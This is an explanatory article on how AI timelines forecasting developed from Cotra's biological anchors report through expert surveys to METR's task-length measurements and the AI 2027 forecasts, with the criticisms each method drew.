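# How AI timelines forecasting moved from biological anchors to measured capability trends, 2020–2025

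## Forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain, 2020–2022

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when a defined event in the development of artificial intelligence might happen. For instance, a forecast may give the event a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which is the median date. The choice of event matters as much as the numbers, because the date for AI that can do a programmer's job is a poor guide to the date for AI that remakes the whole economy. In the best-known forecast of the early 2020s, the event was transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

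Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made that forecast in 2020. Cotra tried to predict when TAI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. The method is called biological anchors, or bio anchors, because each estimate starts from a quantity in nature.

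Forecasts of this kind measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A model learns from data in a training run, whose size is the total FLOP it uses. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since a base year. If better algorithms have halved the computation needed since 2020, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms.

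Forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain is a much older idea than Cotra's report. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg all based their forecasts on the number of operations per second that a brain performs. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each expected it in the late 2020s. Cotra's main change was to consider the computation needed to train such a system, rather than the computation needed to run one, as the earlier writers had.

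### How much computation training would take

Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. She asked readers not to share its graphs widely and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she was estimating a proxy for TAI, which was when someone could afford to train a single model that would bring about the transformation if copied and deployed everywhere. She did not think TAI would necessarily arrive that way.

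Cotra first estimated the brain's computing speed at 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a median of 10¹⁵. She based this on the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, and on guesses at how many FLOP it takes to imitate one firing. She then multiplied the median by ten, giving 10¹⁶, to allow for AI software being less efficient than the brain. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, described this step as an intuitive guess. One input was a comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano, who had found human-made devices 100 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use. Another was Cotra's impression of how AI systems compare with animals. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee.

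The next quantity is the size of the model. In Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the ratio of computation to parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) comes from the neural networks of the day. At that ratio a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra's median assumption was that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. The training requirement is then:

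training FLOP = F × H × (K × P⁰·⁸)

Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, K is a constant, and the bracketed term is the number of training examples. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs to get one useful training signal. A model learning to predict the next word gets a signal about once a second, but a model learning from whether its research projects succeed might get one only after months of running. If the number of examples is fixed, a horizon a thousand times longer makes training take a thousand times more compute.

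The middle of Cotra's "medium" horizon range is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Shah estimated that the model would need about 10¹³ examples, which gives 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP per second of horizon. Cotra's central figure was ten times higher, at 10³⁰, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions where Shah multiplied medians. Multiplying 10³⁰ by 32,000 gives about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, some 300 billion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

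Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her case for a long horizon began with how slowly machines learn. AlphaStar had played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning algorithm by hand. They would have to train a model to be good at learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection had produced that ability in animals over many generations, each lasting months or years, and Cotra took the length of a generation as a naive first guess at the horizon.

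There were also reasons to expect a much shorter horizon. A model can get quick feedback by imitating human experts, or by learning from overseers who reward behaviour likely to pay off later. Long chains of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn separately. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. Cotra leaned towards long horizons at first but ended undecided. The report's technical reviewers disputed this part more than any other, and some thought the most important tasks, perhaps all of them, would need only short horizons.

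Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to about age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since the first neurons (about 10¹⁶ seconds) by the total computation per second of all living animals. She assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at a time, each roughly like a nematode worm and performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the genome anchor, she kept the brain-sized computation and used a horizon of years, but cut the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome.

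| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per training signal | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks per training signal | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
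| Neural network, long horizon | 8.8 hours to 32 years per training signal, with a median of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brain computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to give the smallest training run that would work with the algorithms of 2020. She gave the lifetime anchor a low weight because, if it were right, a company could already have trained a transformative model, or come close, for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. For the same reason, she removed the part of every anchor's distribution below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to the part between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ in the table. She also gave the genome anchor a low weight, citing the mouse genome, which is about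 as large as the human one. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learns new video games as fast as a person should have cost a little over $2 million to train, but nobody had built one.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then forecast how fast the requirement would fall, budgets would grow and hardware would improve. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would rise from around $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based the ceiling on government spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the requirement every two to three years, until it had fallen by a factor of between 10 and 100,000.

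With single values in place of her distributions, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date in the mid-2040s. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years through algorithmic progress, it falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to about 3 × 10³¹ in 2045. A dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy 10²⁰ in 2045. If American GDP grows at 3% a year, 1% of it would by then be a little over $400 billion, enough for about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

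The full model, a weighted combination of all the anchors, gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In a table published in 2022 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the probability reaches 78% by 2100, so the 90% point falls after 2100. The tail is long partly because Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if the true requirement exceeded the evolution anchor.

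Later accounts give the median as 2050, 2052, 2053 or 2055. The model's output was 2052, but this estimates only when one training run would become affordable. TAI could come later if data or regulation delayed it, or earlier if someone found a cheaper route than a single giant model. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded to 2050. The earliest and latest medians she found plausible were 2040 and 2080. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

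Algorithmic progress was the input with the weakest support. Cotra acknowledged this, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" (quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten). Her main source was a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the landmark 2012 classifier. The latest model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also drew on Christiano's reading of an older study of six other domains, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

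Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, because image classification has a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly, and nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model in that way. She added that many readers would want to change the figure, and that some would think it more reasonable to adjust in the other direction. Over 25 years, a halving every 16 months cuts the requirement by a factor of several hundred thousand, compared with a thousand for a halving every 2.5 years. Actual progress turned out to be much faster than Cotra had assumed.

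### How Open Philanthropy used the forecast, and the objections

The report strongly influenced Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, though it did not state the organisation's institutional view. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* presented it to lay readers in 2021 as the most informative forecast available, and gave its probabilities of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He used the forecast to consider how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in human history. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he called the method the biggest "non-trust-based input" to his thinking about timelines, meaning the biggest that did not depend on trusting other people's judgement.

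Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) His central claim was that brains place no useful constraint on how engineers will build AI. As Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute explains the argument, an AI system uses some particular algorithm, and there is no reason to expect that algorithm to be about as efficient as the brain. The evolution anchor is even weaker on this view, because evolution and scientific research are such different ways of designing something that the computing power needed for one is no guide to the computing power needed for the other.

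Cotra's model partly addressed this objection with a term for algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing power needed to train AI each year. Yudkowsky thought a smooth rate could not capture the change of paradigm he expected, after which the old calculation would no longer apply. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. This also led Yudkowsky to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers had decades to find better ones, so either deep learning would succeed early or something else would overtake it. He offered few dates of his own. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, mentions only a not wholly serious bet at even odds on 2030.

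He also objected to the record of such forecasts. In the exchange that Alexander imagines between the two sides, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. Moravec's forecasts fit this complaint, since over eleven years he moved his predicted date thirty years later. Kurzweil and Legg also reasoned from the brain's computing power, but their forecasts fit the complaint less well, because they predicted the late 2020s, which by 2026 was within the range that forecasters were seriously discussing.

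Karnofsky replied that most of the essay was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He agreed that nobody was likely to build TAI by brute-force trial and error in one enormous training run. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasted the method with climate modeling, in which scientists try to include every major factor and arrive at a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so he thought it could show which probabilities would be hard to defend but not which year was most likely. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky put the probability of TAI by then at 50% and said he would struggle to understand an estimate below 25% or above 75%.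 He gave a probability of two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036, and had little sympathy for estimates above 50% for 2036.

This reply is more convincing for late dates than for early ones. If even a wasteful method becomes affordable by a certain year, a forecaster who does not expect transformative AI by then has to name some other obstacle. Epoch AI makes a similar point when it calls the single-big-model question a "soft upper bound" on the date. But, as Yudkowsky argued, the cost of a wasteful method does not set a minimum cost for a clever one. Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm would arrive before 2036 only because he saw no particular reason to expect one, which is a judgement about research and does not depend on estimates of the brain's computing power.

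The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate comparison with nature contributed little to its result, which came from assuming that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it does, enough computation for almost anything eventually becomes affordable, even for a rerun of evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thought the point about Moore's law unfair, because every forecast takes some background conditions for granted and Cotra still had to work out what followed from hers.

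The broader criticism, that a few guessed growth rates determine the forecast, has better support. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Changing the growth rates has a far larger effect. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's training requirements but replaces her figures for hardware cost, spending and algorithmic efficiency with those of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) who took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. This moves the median forecast from 2050 to about 2090.

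## How expert forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2024

The superforecasters' figures implied a later date, but in the same year Cotra moved her own forecast earlier. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported the change on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cotra now gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050.

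Her most important reason was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up the remaining work. If people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but AI systems made the field ten times faster, the AI scientist would arrive after one year.

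The lower bar also allowed a shorter effective horizon length. Cotra had used long horizons because she believed a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as people do. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that training a model to do this was taking less compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need the ability. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, so a model trained inefficiently on short coding tasks might be enough. She therefore gave significant weight to a brain-sized language model with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon range.

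Ajeya Cotra also shortened her timelines because a dollar bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed. Deep learning had kept improving with scale rather than stalling, and scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Other evidence favored longer timelines. DeepMind's Chinchilla study implied that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had allowed for. Companies were also selling language models less vigorously than she had expected, though that observation was soon out of date after ChatGPT's release.

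A good part of Cotra's ten-year shift came from rethinking what transformative AI would require, and much less came from new measurements. The argument also depends on human labour being the limit on AI research. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computation, automating their work speeds up research far less. The benchmark gains Cotra cited had come largely from simple methods run on a lot of hardware.

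Cotra acknowledged that her numbers were uncertain. Readers pointed out that her probabilities implied a chance of almost 4% a year in the late 2030s but only 1% a year in the 2040s. She replied that spending on training was growing too fast to last, so the chance per year should drop once it slowed, though she was unsure of the details. She also described social pressure both for and against shortening her timelines. A large change would make her earlier report look worse, but most of the people around her already expected AI soon, and for two years they had criticised her dates almost entirely for being too late.

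### Hobbhahn's changes to the model

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the inputs to Cotra's 2020 model. He assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for training every 1.3 to 1.6 years, whereas Cotra had assumed at least two years. He argued that language models were improving faster than the image classifiers she had based her estimate on. Her estimate also left out compilers, software libraries and other tools that get more out of each chip, as well as any help from AI itself.

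He also assumed that a transformative model could run on about a third of the brain's computation, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's computation. People learn from little data and under a tight energy budget, and he thought brains might not need to be as large if people had more data to learn from. He cut the weight on the genome anchor from 10% to 1% and on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. Only his assumption of slower hardware improvement pushed the forecast later. The model's median was 2036, or 2032 with more aggressive inputs. His personal median was 2041 because he added time for wars, pandemics and other disruptions that the model ignores.

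Hobbhahn also criticized the model as overconfident because it used a wide distribution for the training requirement but single fixed values for the rates at which algorithms and hardware improve. Small errors in those rates compound over decades, so the range of dates should be wider than the one Cotra reported. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective suggests that if Cotra had used distributions for the rates too, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Hobbhahn's own version kept the single values, and he widened only his personal forecast, by hand.

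By December 2023 his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier. He had dropped his objection about hardware because chips, measured by the low-precision arithmetic that machine learning uses, were improving faster than he had thought. He also credited arguments from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, with shortening his timelines several times. He gave substantial probability to AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026, but no such system arrived by then.

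### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, kept her general method but let AI speed up its own development. He circulated a draft in January 2023, and the full report, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), followed in June. His starting point is the same product that Cotra used:

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

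In Cotra's model these quantities follow preset trends. Davidson instead made software and hardware progress depend on research effort, and let AI take over part of that research before it can do everything. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute to train than AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

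In the simulation, a larger training run lets AI do more tasks. This speeds up research and economic growth, which makes the next training run larger. In a simplified version, if AI does a share x of the work, total output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the rest. With unlimited copies of the AI, it rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by between two and eight. The exponent of three reflects a guess about how much the remaining human tasks slow everything else down, and the same uncertainty affects Cotra's argument about automating research.

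Across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model. Some later accounts give Davidson's date as 2040, probably based on a single run with his best-guess inputs. That run gives 2044, or about five years earlier if developers can make up for a smaller training run by running the model for longer. Davidson estimated that AI's help with research and growth brought the date forward by about six years and faster growth in spending by about two, while some smaller changes pushed it back.

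Davidson was forecasting AI that companies could profitably put to work on any cognitive task within a year of trying. This was a more demanding event than Cotra's, so he raised her distribution of training requirements tenfold, to a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP. He kept her assumption that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, although most of the measurements he knew of suggested one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by another two to five years, so Hobbhahn's main correction would add to Davidson's. Both got earlier dates while still reasoning mainly from the computation needed to match a brain.

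Davidson's model assumes that investors will "wake up" to AI and spend much more on it once it can do about 6% of cognitive tasks. In his main scenario this happens in about 2034, which Scott Alexander already thought was far too late in mid-2023. The assumed link between compute and automation produces odd results. If full automation becomes a thousand times harder while 20% automation stays as hard as before, investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, only because the formula reduces the compute needed to automate the easiest tasks.

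Cotra's 2040 and Davidson's 2043 roughly agree, but they aren't independent, because Cotra drew on Davidson's research for her update months before he released it. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) raises the broader suspicion that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps unconsciously, until the answer matches what people around them already believe. Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and a modeller who gets a strange date will naturally check the inputs again. Alexander was less suspicious of Davidson's claim that AI would go from 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match.

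Not everyone shortened their forecasts. Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and offered five arguments for a later median, which Davidson encouraged him to publish. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a far more sceptical estimate. One of its conditions is a new kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that does not have to happen in sequence, and it puts the chance of this at 40%. A commenter replied that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so a machine that learned as people do would have more than enough time before 2043.

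### What machine-learning researchers expected

Cotra, Hobbhahn and Davidson all worked on versions of one model and read each other's work. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a much wider set of people. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 it put nearly identical questions to researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

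*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the 2016 survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 17% responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which ran in the autumn of 2023 and drew on six publication venues, up from two in the earlier surveys.

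| Survey | Responses | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that fits the flat period. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, under a slightly looser definition that required machines to do "every or almost every" human task. Among the few who had also taken part in 2016, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

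The 69-year gap between the two dates in the 2023 survey is hard to justify. If machines can do every task by 2047, they should be able to do every occupation by about the same time. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap but suggested several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have forecast adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

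Another change of wording halved the forecast time to HLMI. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. The published date of 2047 weights the two versions equally, but nobody knows which is more accurate, so it is a poor guide to when researchers really expect HLMI. The fall since 2022 is more trustworthy, because AI Impacts combined the same two versions in both years, and even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues also found that adding more venues had no notable effect on opinion.

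ChatGPT may have contributed to this fall, but it cannot explain the earlier one among specialist forecasters. Stein-Perlman reported Cotra's change of mind on 3 August 2022, the day AI Impacts closed its 2022 survey, in which machine-learning researchers as a group still expected HLMI in about 2060. Davidson's report came out after ChatGPT, but his forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), attributes his shorter timelines to rising investment, AI's help with research, plentiful computing power for running models and faster algorithmic progress. Cotra had already made part of this argument in August 2022.

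For the wider field, the timing of the shift in forecasts fits ChatGPT's release much better. But GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's first Claude models and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI also came out in the year between the surveys. With only one survey on each side of these events, and mostly different respondents, there is no way to separate their effects.

The later forecast is not necessarily better founded than the earlier one. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill in forecasting. The researchers' expectations for specific abilities also changed much less than their date for HLMI. Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. They already expected most such tasks within about a decade, which left less room for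 large changes.

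## Forecasting from measured task length: METR and AI 2027

Survey respondents had to guess when AI would manage particular tasks, and the compute models included no direct measurement of AI abilities. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems' abilities, published a measurement that forecasters could extrapolate. METR estimated each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI itself may work for only a few minutes on a task that takes a person two hours.

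METR's time horizon is a test result for a finished system, and a longer one means the system is more capable. Cotra's similarly named effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs per training signal. A longer horizon length increases the compute needed for training and so pushes the forecast later.

### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three sets. METR wrote 66 of them for the study. Each is a single step in a programmer's work that takes a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research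 problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does.

METR then needed to know how long the tasks take people. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the longer tasks, and METR's own staff did the shortest ones. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. METR left out failed attempts because many contractors lacked the right expertise or gave up early, which their pay scheme encouraged. This probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since more than half the attempts at many of them failed. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

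Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns zero into 50%, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. For an 80% chance, the number inside σ must be about 1.39, which requires a shorter task. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in a later revision of the paper, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so its 80% horizon was between 18 and 28 minutes.

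The same two fitted numbers determine both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can shorten when the model gets better at its hardest tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

The last step was to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and the best model in March 2025 had one of about an hour. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). For models released from 2024 onwards the doubling time was 143 days, but there were only seven of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of real fixes to open-source software, it was around 70 days. Kwa and colleagues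 thought this was probably too short, because its raters had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take.

Extending the seven-month trend gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029, and extending the faster recent trend gives 2027. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, the seven-month trend would reach one month only 3.3 doublings later, a delay of a little under two years.

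It is less clear what kind of work the tasks represent. All are scored automatically, none involves working with other people, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others. They also gave contractors some repairs that METR needed for its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and one repair took contractors 81 minutes and staff 5 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore corresponds more closely to an hour of work by a capable newcomer than by an experienced employee.

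### AI 2027's two methods

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence within a single year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the scenario's dates. Nikola Jurkovic had also worked on METR's paper.

AI 2027 forecasts when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. An SC is an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. A company with an SC could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. The definition does not require an SC to choose which experiments to run.

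The first method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an SC. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's leading model in March 2025. The median doubling time is 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven-month trend and the faster but less certain recent trends.

The two forecasters disagreed most about how long a horizon an SC would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months. METR's human contractors scored a horizon of about 90 minutes by the same method, so AI might surpass people at many coding tasks well before its measured horizon reached years. Eli Lifland thought an SC would need to handle real projects of about six months. He raised this to ten working years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its contractors were slower than a company's best engineers. His 80% range ran from one month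 to 1,200 years.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. In a simplified calculation, n doublings at a constant 4.5 months each take 4.5 × n months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, which is a form of superexponential growth, the total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
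|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon needed for an SC | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | about 10 | about 16 |
| Date at a steady rate | late 2028 | 2031 |
| Date if each doubling takes 10% less time | August 2027 | spring 2028 |

Lifland gave steady growth and superexponential growth a 45% probability each, while Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave a 10% probability to the trend slowing down.

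The calculation leaves out the model's other adjustments. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they have released. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research in the meantime. This last assumption is probably the main reason Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than either of his dates in the table.

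The second method starts with a curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to the best AI scores on RE-Bench. They expected these scores to match those of the best human experts, which they called saturation, in about 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack, such as the ability to handle large codebases or to work without automatic feedback, and estimated how many months of progress it would take to close each gap. They shortened the total to allow for AI's help with research, then added it to the saturation date to get the date of the SC.

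Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also used this method, and their combined forecast date was several years later. They allowed about 18 months for learning to work without outside feedback, while Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three. They also expected large codebases to take 11 months rather than three, and doubted that training data for such work would be easy to produce.

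| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and remaining gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The overall judgements allow for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy. Even Jurkovic's put the superhuman coder (SC) a year later than the scenario did, because the scenario used one of the most likely single years rather than the median.

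### Criticism, corrections and grading

In this kind of superexponential growth, the doubling times add up to a finite total of 45 months, so the curve passes every possible horizon by December 2028. The starting point has little effect on the date. If the AI of March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, the curve would still reach Lifland's ten working years in about September 2028, five months later than from a 15-minute starting point. With a constant doubling time, the same change would delay the date by more than three and a half years.

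A central argument of the blogger titotal's long critique in June 2025 was that the superexponential assumption drove the early dates and had little support. Lifland and Jurkovic had given two main reasons for it. One was the faster trend since 2024, which was based on few models. The other was an analogy with people, for whom the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one day to two. They admitted that the analogy might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

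Lifland answered the starting-point problem by arguing that the probability of superexponential growth should depend on the starting point, so someone who starts the extrapolation from a much shorter horizon should also think such growth less likely at that stage. He also placed more weight on the second method, where the assumption matters less. This is a fair defence of the probabilities, but they remain a matter of judgement that METR's measurements cannot yet replace. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to METR's 2026 data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

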